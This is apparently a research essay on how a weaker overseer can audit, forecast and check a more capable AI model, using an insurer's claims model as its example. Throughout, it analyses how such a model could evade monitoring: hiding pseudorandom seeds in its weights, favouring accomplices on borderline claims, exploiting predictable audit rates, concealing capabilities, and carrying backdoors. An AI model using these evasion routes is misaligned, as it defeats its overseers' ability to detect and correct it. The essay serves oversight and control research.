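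These results apply only if one-way functions don't exist, and most theorists believe they do. They are still useful in practice because they show that a model short of random bits has no strategy for staying unpredictable that would work even if secure pseudorandom generators were impossible.

### Players with a fixed number of states

Game theorists had already studied unequal players using a simpler measure of size, the number of states in a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states. The automaton's current state determines its pick, and the opponent's pick then determines its next state. Each player chooses an automaton before the game, possibly at random, and the two automata then play each other indefinitely.

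Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a larger automaton gains almost nothing in a repeated zero-sum game if it is only polynomially larger. As both automata grow, the average payoff approaches the value of the one-round game, even if one has k states and the other has k⁵.

Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a short proof. The smaller player tosses k coins before the game and builds an automaton that plays the k results in order, over and over. Suppose a predictor with m states starts one of these cycles in some particular state. Its forecasts depend only on that state and on the answers since then, so against random answers each one is right half the time. For matching pennies, the chance that it wins more than ε a round over the whole cycle is at most

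e^(−ε²k/2).

The predictor might start the cycle in any of its m states, so the chance that at least one of them would do so well is at most m times as large. If k = 1,000 and the predictor has a million states, a thousand times as many as its opponent, there is at most a 0.2 per cent chance that the predictor can ever be right more than 60 per cent of the time over a cycle.

To forecast nearly every pick by an automaton with k states, the predictor needs about 2ᵏ states. In Neyman's method, the predictor stores a long list of random guesses, each covering k successive picks, and tries them one after another. Each guess has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being entirely correct. When one succeeds, the smaller automaton must have returned to an earlier state, since it has only k states. If the predictor has also guessed where that loop begins, which happens about once in k tries, it can repeat the same forecasts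 for ever and always be right. The list needs somewhat more than k × 2ᵏ guesses to make success likely.

In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) located the threshold more exactly. Earlier work had shown that, for large k, 2.001ᵏ states are enough for almost perfect prediction in matching pennies. They showed that 1.999ᵏ states also come close to perfect prediction, so prediction doesn't suddenly become possible at 2ᵏ. With 1.9ᵏ states, the predictor falls short of perfection by a fixed amount, however large k is. How well it can do at exponential sizes well below the threshold was still an open problem.

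The number of states in an automaton is a poor measure of a computer's size, because a machine with m states has only log₂ m bits of memory. A predictor with a million states can store only 20 bits, and an "exponentially larger" one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states can store 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Any ordinary program could record the smaller player's 1,000 picks during the first cycle and predict all of them from then on. The smaller player is protected by having a cycle longer than its opponent's memory, and no insurer's model could rely on having one.

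The other limit is time, because the guessing method may take on the order of k³ × 2ᵏ rounds, or over 10³⁰⁰ when k is 1,000. A player with unlimited compute would learn much faster, and Budinich and Fortnow's theorem gives an estimate. For matching pennies there are at most 2ᵏ × k²ᵏ automata with k states, so choosing one at random takes at most about 21,000 random bits when k is 1,000. The majority vote would therefore make no more than about 10,500 mistakes on average, however long the game lasted. The insurer's model would process that many claims in eleven days.

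### What private coins guarantee

The overseer can avoid most of these complications by tossing real coins in private. In any zero-sum game, a suitable mixed strategy, called a minmax strategy, earns at least the value of the game on average, however much compute the opponent has. In matching pennies, this strategy is to toss a fair coin.

In matching pennies, this guarantee is no better than random guessing. The overseer does better in a game where it can check some of the model's actions instead of predicting them.

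### Auditing at random

Suppose the model can depart from the intended policy on any claim, for example by paying an accomplice. If the overseer doesn't look, the departure gains the model 1. If the overseer audits the claim, it discovers the departure, cancels the gain and imposes a penalty that leaves the model 19 worse off than if it had behaved. An audit might be a full investigation of the claim, or in some cases a rerun of the model. The model's payoffs are:

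| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows the intended policy | 0 | 0 |
| Model deviates | −19 | +1 |

If the overseer audits each claim with probability q, a deviation is worth on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 19 = 1 − 20q.

At q = 5 per cent, the model's expected gain from deviating is zero, so it has no incentive to deviate. At 6 per cent, it loses 0.2 on average each time it deviates. In general, if the model gains g from an undetected deviation and loses L when caught, the overseer must audit at least a share g/(g + L) of the claims to remove the incentive. At 5 per cent, the insurer would audit about 50 claims a day instead of 1,000.

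The model's compute doesn't affect this calculation, because simulating the overseer doesn't reveal the overseer's private coin tosses. The overseer also needs little randomness. Selecting claims at a rate of 5 per cent uses about 0.29 bits of entropy per claim, or fewer than 300 bits a day.

#### Keeping the selection unpredictable

If the overseer audited on a fixed schedule, such as every twentieth claim, the model could deviate on the other 950 and gain 950 a day. The model can also gain when audits are only partly predictable. Suppose the overseer receives equal numbers of car and home claims, and audits 8 per cent of car claims and 2 per cent of home claims. It audits 5 per cent overall, but the model gains an average of 0.6 from each deviation on a home claim, or 300 a day. The overseer has to audit at least 5 per cent of every kind of claim that the model can tell apart, and a model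 with more compute may be able to tell apart more kinds.

#### Recognising a deviation

The most important assumption is that an audit recognises a deviation when it sees one. If an audit detects only a share r of deviations, each deviation is worth 1 − 20qr, and the overseer must audit at least a share 0.05/r of the claims:

| Share of deviations an audit detects | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|
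| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |
| Less than 5% | No rate is enough |

This makes the model's compute matter again. Private coins hide which claims the overseer will audit, but they don't improve the audit. A stronger model can search for deviations that look like honest decisions, so the relevant r is that of the deviation most likely to survive an audit, and it may be far below the average. An overseer that detects 90 per cent of known frauds can't conclude that it would detect 90 per cent of those a stronger model would choose.

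False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because a model that may pay the penalty anyway has less reason to behave. If an audit condemns a share f of honest decisions, and each such mistake costs the model 19, the condition becomes

q × (20r − 19f) ≥ 1.

With r = 50 per cent and f = 30 per cent, the overseer must audit 23 per cent of claims instead of 10.

#### Making the penalty count

The penalty of 19 has to be a loss by the model's own standards. Retraining or shutting down a model deters it only if it wants to avoid that, and an overseer that doesn't know the model's goals can't be sure what the model would count as a loss. The audit rate needed also depends on how large the gain from fraud is relative to the penalty. If one fraudulent payment were worth 100 to the model and the penalty stayed at 19, the overseer would have to audit 84 per cent of claims.

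The overseer must also penalize each deviation it finds, or stop the model at the first one. Suppose instead that it reviews the day's audits every evening and imposes a single penalty of 19 if any found a deviation. A model that deviates once that day gains nothing on average. One that deviates 100 times will almost certainly be caught, but it keeps about 95 gains and loses 19 to the penalty, for a net gain of about 76.

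Finally, the overseer has to keep auditing when it finds nothing. Suppose each audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and catching a deviation raises it by 50. If the model never deviates, every audit is wasted, and an overseer free to change its rate would be tempted to stop. The model would then start deviating again. If neither side can commit to a rate, then in equilibrium the overseer audits 5 per cent of claims and the model deviates on 2 per cent, the rate at which an audit's expected net payoff is zero. To bring deviations down to zero, the overseer must commit to auditing slightly more than 5 per cent of claims, even though it expects those audits to find nothing.

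Even a perfect audit catches only actions that are wrong in themselves, so it can't catch a model that favours its accomplices on borderline claims, where no single answer looks wrong.

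## What a weaker overseer can still forecast

If the insurer's model uses a pseudorandom function to decide borderline claims, the overseer can still predict with near certainty that it will approve clear-cut honest claims, and can give each borderline claim a 50 per cent chance of approval. Three complexity theorists proved in 2009 that such a forecaster exists for every policy.

### Odds that pass every test

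Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* allows any policy, even one that took unlimited compute to produce. Let g(x) be the probability that the model answers yes to claim x, and let h(x) be the forecaster's probability. A test reads one claim and one answer, and its advantage now measures how well it distinguishes the model's answers from random answers that are yes with probability h(x). For any class of tests and any ε, some forecaster keeps every test's advantage to at most ε and needs only about 1/ε² times as much compute as one test.

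The proof builds the forecaster by correcting it wherever a test finds a fault. For each claim x, let f(x) be the test's output on a yes minus its output on a no, so that f(x) is 1, 0 or −1. The test's advantage is then the absolute value of

E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))],

where E is the average over the claims the insurer receives. A slightly simplified version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with h(x) = 0 for every claim.
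2. Look for a test whose f, or its negative, makes this average greater than ε.
3. If there is one, add ε times that function to the forecasts. Reset any forecast below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, then return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

At the start, the average squared error E[(g − h)²] is at most 1. Each correction lowers it by

2εE[f(g − h)] − ε²E[f²],

which is more than 2ε² − ε² = ε². Resetting a forecast only brings it closer to g(x), since g(x) lies between 0 and 1. The error can't fall below zero, so the procedure makes at most 1/ε² corrections. At ε = 0.01 that is 10,000, and the finished forecaster has to run up to 10,000 tests on each claim and add up the results.

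The guarantee is weak for small groups of claims. Suppose storm damage makes up 10 per cent of claims, and the model pays 80 per cent of storm claims while the current forecast is 60 per cent. A test that picks out storm claims has an advantage of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the procedure raises those forecasts one percentage point at a time. The corrections stop at 70 per cent, when the advantage has fallen to 0.01, and the forecast is still ten points too low. A group that makes up less than 1 per cent of claims may never trigger a correction. If hail damage to greenhouses is that rare, the model could refuse every such claim while the forecaster predicted that it would pay them all.

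*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that machine-learning researchers call the same condition multiaccuracy. It requires the forecasts to be right on average, within the tolerance, over every group that the tests can pick out. It doesn't ensure that the model pays 70 per cent of the claims to which the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of payment. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) describes stronger versions in which the tests also take the forecast as input, and notes that adding this kind of calibration to multiaccuracy requires very few extra resources.

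### What the forecaster costs

The forecaster is larger than the tests it fools, so an overseer with a fixed budget has to choose between a small ε and powerful tests. Ignoring constant factors, an overseer with 10¹² gates has these options:

| ε | Corrections, at most | Largest tests it can fool | Share of claims it may get entirely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10¹⁰ gates | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10⁸ gates | 1% |
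| 0.001 | 1 million | 10⁶ gates | 0.1% |

Trevisan and colleagues also show that the forecaster can't in general use less compute than the tests. For any size s, there is a policy slightly too complicated for any circuit of that size to predict. A somewhat larger test can compute the policy and compare it with the answers, so any forecaster of size s fails that test. Dwork and Tankala cite a further result that any forecaster using the tests only as black boxes must run them at least on the order of 1/ε² times.

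If the policy gives each claim a fixed answer, an overseer could guess that answer by drawing at random with the forecaster's odds. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this method is wrong at most about twice as often as any predictor in the class.

### Finding the forecaster

Step 2 of the procedure assumes that someone can find a test with an advantage whenever one exists. This is practical with a short list of tests. An overseer with a million tests can run them all on the same stored answers. It needs about 380,000 answers, or just over a year of the insurer's claims, to estimate each test's average on the model's answers to within 0.005. Later corrections need no new answers, because those averages don't depend on the forecasts.

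The class of all circuits with 10⁸ gates has about 2 to the power of 5.5 billion members, far too many to search. It also includes circuits that nobody could find in practice. Suppose the model decides borderline claims with a pseudorandom function that takes 10,000 gates. The class then contains a circuit that computes this function with the model's seed built in. This circuit matches every answer, so the procedure has to keep correcting the forecasts until they nearly match the answers too. The forecaster in the theorem would therefore predict the model's individual answers, but finding that forecaster would mean finding the seed.

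An overseer limited to efficient search will stop much earlier, assigning 50 per cent to every borderline claim. Nobody without the seed can find a test that shows those odds to be wrong. If the model's answers came instead from a fixed table filled in by coin tosses, no small circuit could hold more than a tiny part of the table, and even the theorem's forecaster would stay close to 50 per cent.

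In practice, an overseer would train a neural network rather than search through circuits. Dwork and Tankala report a 2024 result that supports this approach. Except at a limited number of network sizes, a network with the smallest squared error possible for its size makes multicalibrated forecasts, which pass even tests that use the forecast as an input. The result doesn't cover a network whose training stopped before reaching that minimum.

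### Fooling larger tests

Dwork and Tankala's *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that a forecaster can sometimes fool tests much larger than itself. The 2009 theorem covers every test size s, and the lower bound uses a policy chosen to be hard for that size. If the policy is fixed first, the forecaster's size can be chosen to suit it. For every policy, exponent k and ε, there is some size s at which a forecaster with s gates fools all tests with up to sᵏ gates.

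The reason is again that the squared error can fall only a limited number of times. We start with a small forecaster of size s. If some test of size sᵏ exposes it, we add that test as a correction, which makes the forecaster about as large as the test and lowers the squared error by at least ε². We then repeat the search with s set to the new size. This can happen at most 1/ε² times, so we must reach a forecaster that no test of size sᵏ exposes, where s is that forecaster's own size.

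The size that works may be too large for the overseer. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, up to 100 attempts can fail, and each failure squares the forecaster's size. An overseer with a trillion gates that starts from 256 can square the size only twice, to about 65,000 and then 4.3 billion gates. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these three sizes works. It does show that there are at most 100 sizes at which a moderately larger tester would find much that the forecaster had missed, so for most sizes the tester would find little.

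Forecasting longer answers also takes more compute. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends the 2009 theorem to policies that write ℓ bits instead of one, but the forecaster's size grows with 2^ℓ. Ten bits multiply it by about a thousand and 100 bits by about 10³⁰. In Cao and Vempala's result on next-token prediction, the network grows only polynomially with the length of the text, which suggests that an overseer should forecast long answers one piece at a time.

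### Learning the odds by watching

The 2009 theorem assumes a fixed policy and a fixed mix of claims. *Logical Induction* (2016) studies a forecaster that must assign a probability to each of an endless sequence of mathematical statements, long before it could prove or refute them. If the insurer's model is a fixed program with a fixed seed, "the model pays claim number n" is a statement of this kind.

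"Logical Induction" treats the forecaster's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the forecaster must buy and sell at the prices it sets. The forecaster is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

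One of its theorems concerns sequences that look random. Let Tₙ be 1 if statement n is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

(w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

for every choice of weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity and that a trader could compute efficiently from the prices so far. In other words, no efficient rule can pick out days on which the statements are true more often, or less often, than p. The theorem is that the forecaster's price for statement n on day n then approaches p. Roughly, if the price kept falling well below p, a trader could buy on those days and profit without limit, and if it kept rising well above p, a trader could sell.

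The paper's example is the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, when the digit is too far along for anyone to calculate in time. A logical inductor learns to give each such claim a probability of 10 per cent. Similarly, if the insurer's model pays a pseudorandom 70 per cent of borderline claims, the forecaster's probabilities will approach 70 per cent without anyone telling it the frequency or the rule. But the weights may depend on the forecaster's own prices, so the model's decisions aren't pseudorandom in this sense if it sees the prices and contradicts them.

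Correct odds can look wrong for a long time if many outcomes depend on a single hidden choice. *Logical Induction* describes statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides the truth of a whole cluster. Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so after each one, at least 90 per cent of the statements so far have the same truth value, even though 50 per cent was the right forecast for each. A stronger version of the theorem handles this by comparing only statements far enough apart that each outcome is known before the next one counts. Similarly, if an overseer learns years later that 1,000 of its forecasts were wrong, they count as a single mistake if they all depended on one decision.

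These guarantees hold only in the limit. The paper sets no bound on how long the prices take to come close to p. A forecaster whose prices are nonsense for any finite number of days still counts as a logical inductor, so it could be wrong about every claim the insurer ever receives. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

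### Acting on the odds

An overseer must also decide how to act on its forecasts, which is harder because it sees only the result of the option it takes. If it sends a claim to a human adjuster, it never learns what would have happened if it had accepted the model's answer. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the traders with hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis whose promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, and it may reject one only if the actual rewards have fallen short of those promised. The agent's estimates must also not exceed, on average, the rewards it gets.

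Suppose accepting the model's answer on a borderline claim is worth a pseudorandom amount that averages 0.5, and sending the claim to an adjuster is always worth 0.6. An agent that meets these conditions learns to send these claims to the adjuster. More generally, if one option's rewards look random to the agent and have an efficiently computable mean, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least that mean.

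The theory also covers an environment that predicts the agent. In one example, the agent chooses between a certain reward of ½ and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the certain reward, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the second option therefore always gets 0, so the agent learns to take the ½. Likewise, an overseer whose forecasts the model always contradicts would learn to stop betting on them if it had another option with a reliable reward.

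Matching pennies has no such option. When two of these agents play each other, each is guaranteed only the best payoff it could secure with a single fixed pick. If a correct forecast is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that guarantee is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately don't require their agents to randomize, so an overseer would have to add its own randomness, such as a coin flip the model can't see.

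Like the 2009 forecaster, the agent needs slightly more compute than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent can't meet the conditions for all hypotheses that run within a given time limit if it must run within that limit too. It can if its own limit grows even slightly faster than theirs.

### How much harm can hide

An overseer may care less about the exact odds of each answer than about how often the model does harm. Let H be a program that outputs 1 if a record of claims and answers contains harm. Like the audit discussed earlier, H is itself a test, so if it fits within the overseer's budget, and the actual and intended policies are indistinguishable to within ε at that budget, then

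Pr[H outputs 1 on the actual policy] ≤ Pr[H outputs 1 on the intended policy] + ε.

The bound requires no forecast of any single answer, and it holds however much compute the model has.

The premise that the policies are indistinguishable is hard to establish, because finding no difference in tests doesn't prove it. An overseer that has already written H doesn't need the premise, because it can run H on a sample of the model's records and count how many it flags. The premise is useful for harms nobody has thought of yet, since it covers every H within the budget. The overseer can't check the premise by counting for those harms, so support would have to come from elsewhere, such as a theorem about how the model was trained.

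The bound also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose greenhouse claims are 2 per cent of the total and the model wrongly refuses half of them, so 1 per cent of its answers are harmful. If hail raises greenhouse claims to 10 per cent of the total, the share of harmful answers rises to 5 per cent, even though the model's policy hasn't changed. Accomplices who know which claims the model favours can change the mix on purpose.

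#### Harm that is costly to recognise

The bound doesn't apply to H if H needs more compute than the overseer has, which may be the case for honest claims refused on a plausible pretext.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a related limit that doesn't involve compute. The paper describes each evaluator by the pairs of inputs it can't tell apart. The evaluator must reach the same conclusion about both inputs in such a pair. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and perhaps more, can hide the extra ones and behave exactly like a weaker model, so no evaluator that sees only behaviour can tell the two apart. A test can therefore show that a model is able to draw certain distinctions, but never that it is unable to.

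Exact imitation threatens the bound on harm less than it threatens tests of ability, because a model that behaves exactly as the intended policy would does the same amount of harm. The overseer's problem is that the model may stop imitating the policy on claims that the evaluation didn't cover.

Mahran's remedies all change what the evaluator can see, because asking the model harder questions doesn't. A sharper evaluator helps if it can tell the model's replies from those of the model being imitated. A second monitor helps only if it can distinguish two models that the existing monitors confuse, so two monitors with the same blind spots are no better than one. A source of information that the model can't influence also helps, provided the overseer checks it against the other sources. For the insurer, this might be the repair shop's photographs, which could contradict the model's reason for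 refusing a claim. Mahran also recommends testing any detector of concealment on models that really are weak, because some detectors flag these and miss the models that are hiding something.

#### Small probabilities and many actions

A small ε can still allow a great deal of harm if the model acts often enough. When the tests read one answer at a time, the expected number of extra harmful actions is at most ε multiplied by the number of actions:

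| ε | Actions per day | Extra harmful actions per year, at most | Cost of the forecaster, in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,650 | 10⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 37 | 10⁸ |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 10¹² |
| 0.000001 | 1 billion | 365,000 | 10¹² |

At ε = 0.000001, an overseer with a trillion gates has enough compute only for a forecaster that passes tests of about one gate. Checking actions directly takes less compute. If the overseer checks n actions and finds no harm, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm it can recognise is below about 3/n. To bring that bound under one in a million, it must check three million actions, which would take the insurer eight years even if it checked every claim.

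Tests on a whole day's record give a stronger bound, but they still allow the harm to come all on one day. With ε = 0.01 for each day's 1,000 answers taken together, the model could follow the intended policy on 99 days out of 100 and get every claim wrong on the other. If one such day could ruin the insurer, a 1 per cent chance of it each day is far too high.

#### Patterns across answers

The bound covers harm that shows only in a combination of answers, as long as both the tests and H take enough answers together as input. For example, 6,000 claimants might each have five borderline claims, and 200 of those claimants might be the model's accomplices. The intended policy is to toss a coin for every claim. The model instead approves all the accomplices' claims and refuses slightly more of the others to keep its overall approval rate at 50 per cent. Neither the individual payments nor the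 overall approval rate would look wrong.

But under the intended policy, about 188 claimants would have all five claims paid, with a standard deviation of about 13. The model's record would show about 352, far too many to be chance. So the overseer could prove that something was wrong, though it couldn't yet tell which of the 352 were accomplices.

Dwork and Tankala show in general how such evidence adds up when answers are independent. They replace the actual and intended policies with two stand-ins, each of which a test of size s can tell from the original with an advantage of at most ε. Given k answers, an overseer of size s can then tell the original policies apart at most kε better than an overseer with unlimited compute could tell the stand-ins apart from k of their answers. An overseer with a larger budget of about sk/ε² can tell the original policies apart nearly as well as the unlimited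 overseer can tell the stand-ins apart.

To keep the error kε at 0.01 for 1,000 answers, ε must be 0.00001, which makes the larger budget at least 10¹³ times the smaller one, ignoring constants. This improves on an earlier result, for which the same calculation gives 10³³. The theorem doesn't apply if the model coordinates its answers instead of choosing each independently.

#### Harm that shows only later

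Some harm can't be tested for yet because the evidence doesn't exist. For example, a model might refuse a claim by saying that a crack in a wall is old and harmless, and the wall might collapse three years later. In other cases, the evidence may exist, but only an overseer with more compute or a better method could recognise it. The numbers behind the NIST curves were in published standards for 25 years before anyone found the rule that had produced them.

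An overseer can prepare for this by storing every claim and answer where the model can't alter them, so that a stronger overseer can examine them again. At a megabyte per claim, the insurer would need about 365 gigabytes a year. Storing everything also lets the overseer choose which records to audit long after the model has answered, using random numbers generated only then.

Later audits can deter a model that present ones can't. In the earlier auditing example, no rate of auditing was enough if the overseer recognised fewer than 5 per cent of the deviations it audited. Suppose today's overseer recognises 2 per cent and its successor in five years will recognise 50 per cent. The successor has to audit only 10 per cent of the stored records to remove the incentive to deviate, if the penalty also takes back what the model gained. If the model weighs a loss in five years half as much as an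 immediate one, the successor has to audit 20 per cent. The model must also expect the audits to happen and still have something to lose when they do.

Re-examination works best when an event such as a wall collapsing reveals the harm, because the model can't hide that with any amount of compute. It works less well when the model has hidden a pattern with a secure pseudorandom generator, because a seed only a few bits longer may hide the pattern from the later overseer too.

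## Reading, rerunning and checking the model

The theorems so far assume that the overseer sees little more than the model's answers and that the model's seed stays hidden. An overseer that runs the model on its own computers can usually do more. It may be able to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes), supply the randomness the model uses, rerun some of the model's actions, or make the model prove its claims.

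### Reading the weights

A model that decides borderline claims with a pseudorandom function has to store the seed somewhere, most likely in its weights. Even a small overseer that had the seed could run the 10,000-step cryptographic generator from the earlier example and predict every borderline answer.

Knowing the seed doesn't help if the model uses a complexity generator that is too slow for the overseer to run. The overseer would know which calculation gives the next answer but couldn't finish it.

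Finding the seed may also be impossible in practice. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a trained model can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection of its weights will find.

#### Catching a backdoor in use

The overseer has an easier task if it only has to judge the claim in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. A backdoor is a change that makes a policy behave differently on particular inputs, and a trigger is an input that activates it. The game has four steps:

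1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a mix of claims and an original policy from some agreed class.
2. Chance picks one claim from that mix to be the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the original with another policy from the class. The new policy must answer the trigger differently, but it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of claims.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original policy with a random claim or the changed policy with the trigger. The defender can read the whole policy, and must say which case it is in.

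A class of policies is defendable if some method wins with high probability against every attacker.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose every policy in the class pays exactly one claim and refuses all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original policy, it could start with the policy that pays only the trigger and switch to one that pays only some other random claim. In both cases the defender would see a policy that pays one random claim, and would be given a separate, unrelated claim, so it could only guess which policy it had.

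For a defender with unlimited compute, the result depends on how flexible the class of policies is, usually measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of claims for which the class contains a policy matching each possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender fails with probability on the order of dε, up to a maximum of ½, the failure rate from guessing, so defence works when ε is far below 1/d.

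Their defender uses the policy's answers to other claims to predict what the original policy would have said about this one. Each prediction is based on a sample of answers to about 1/(5ε) random claims. The attacker can change at most a fraction ε of all answers, so about four samples in five contain no changed answer. The defender makes many such predictions, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the policy's actual answer. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 claims and the chance of failure is at most about 1.5 per cent. With 2,000 votes, the defender has to run the policy 400 million times.

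A neural network usually has a VC dimension at least as large as its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one claim in a billion. The insurer would take about 2,700 years to receive a billion claims, so such a backdoor would matter only if someone submitted the trigger on purpose.

The prediction method in this proof also takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time defender can replace it with any efficient learning algorithm for the class. Every class that is efficiently learnable from examples is therefore also efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a shared random function. In one of the paper's examples, the policies look random, so no efficient algorithm can learn them. The class is still defendable because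 any two policies differ on about half of all claims, which prevents the attacker from making a small change.

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient method can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than a coin toss, even if the defender can read the whole circuit. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, when two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

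#### Looking at how the answer came about

Decision trees have a defence that takes much less compute. In a decision tree, a claim follows a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint that gives the answer. If every combination of details is equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of claims follows any given path of k questions.

Let the trigger's path have j questions in the original tree and k in the changed one. The two trees disagree about every claim that matches the trigger on all of those questions, and such claims make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, j + k must be at least 40, so at least one path has 20 or more questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random claim follows a path that long with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, which is just under 0.1 per cent. The defender can therefore run the tree only once, raise the alarm whenever the path has 20 or more questions,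 and be wrong in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree reached its answer. They have few other examples. One obstacle is a logical formula found by Thomas Read. It gives a different output from a simpler formula on only one input, yet each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Checking individual gates for unusual inputs would therefore miss the difference.

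They designed the game as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. They admit that the analogy is weakest in its use of a random trigger, because such a system's triggers need not be random. They are also wary of defences based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour. But an overseer that trained the model has a record of the whole training process. In their proof about circuits, the defender could easily detect the trigger if it had the attacker's original key.

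#### Estimating how often a model will fail

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to use that record. The center's researchers want to watch for structure as training adds it to the weights, use it to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The center's *Competing with sampling* says that since 2025 their more specific goal has been to understand a network's outputs better than they could by random sampling.

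Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design and degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. *Low probability estimation*, a page about a talk on this research, describes such an estimator as one that uses the network's structure rather than inductive reasoning from examples.

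The center's example is estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of the first 100 numbers tested do, sampling gives an estimate of 60 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect half and adjusts only for the 100 numbers tested, so its estimate stays almost exactly at 50 per cent. This method doesn't rely on untested cases resembling tested ones. That matters for an overseer, because a model working against it might behave well on every claim the overseer was likely to sample.

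Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved a case of the principle for simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the network's internal values. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, it is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, it was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

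These networks were untrained, and their inputs came from a simple bell-shaped distribution. A trained model has far more structure, and the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate. Even if the method worked on trained models, the overseer would learn how often a model gives a certain answer, rather than which answer it will give in a particular case.

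### Supplying the randomness

Ordinary sampling gives a language model random bits, so the model can be unpredictable without a hidden seed. The overseer can supply those bits itself by setting and recording the sampler's seed.

An overseer that knows the random number used to sample a model's answer can turn good probability estimates into good forecasts. Suppose the software draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and answers yes if u is below the model's probability g. An overseer that estimates this probability as h can forecast yes whenever u is below h and no otherwise. It is wrong only when u falls between g and h, which happens with probability |g − h|. If its estimate is off by five percentage points, it will be right 95 per cent of the time, even when the model's probability is exactly ½.

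That works only if a single draw determines the answer. A model that writes several pages of reasoning first uses thousands of draws, and each one affects what comes next. The overseer would then have to run the model to learn which answer the seed produces. A smaller overseer could still use the recorded seed to check some answers afterwards.

Exact reproduction also requires control over the order in which the machine adds numbers, because rounding can make the total depend on the order. *LLM-42* (2026) describes software that generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in a fixed order and releases it only if the two versions match. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip. On a different type of chip, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities differed by about 10⁻⁷. An error of that size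 in each score would change at most about one in 20 million answers that take a single random draw, but a long text takes many draws, so a change somewhere in it is more likely.

An overseer can also allow for this noise. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how likely the remaining hardware variation is to produce each possible token for a given seed. The overseer can then treat a token as suspicious if that variation would almost never produce it. *DiFR* (2025) likewise checks a model's output by replaying it with shared randomness. Its tests didn't include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft text for it to accept or reject.

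Fixing the sampler's seed or always choosing the most likely token wouldn't remove randomness that the model computes itself. The model could still apply a pseudorandom function to each claim's code, using a seed hidden in its weights. It could also use unpredictable details in the claims, such as the second at which each one arrived.

The insurer could go further and have the model answer yes, no or borderline, then toss a private coin itself for each borderline claim. The model could then no longer favour its accomplices among the claims it called borderline. It could still call an accomplice's borderline claim a clear yes, but an audit can check that answer because it concerns a single claim.

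### Rerunning a sample

Recorded inputs, weights and seeds let the overseer repeat an action and compare the results. It doesn't have to repeat many. Assume that it selects each action with probability 1 per cent, using private coins and only after the model has acted. If 300 actions departed from the recorded computation, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The chance depends on the number of departures and not on the total number of actions:

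| Actions that departed from the record | Chance of repeating at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

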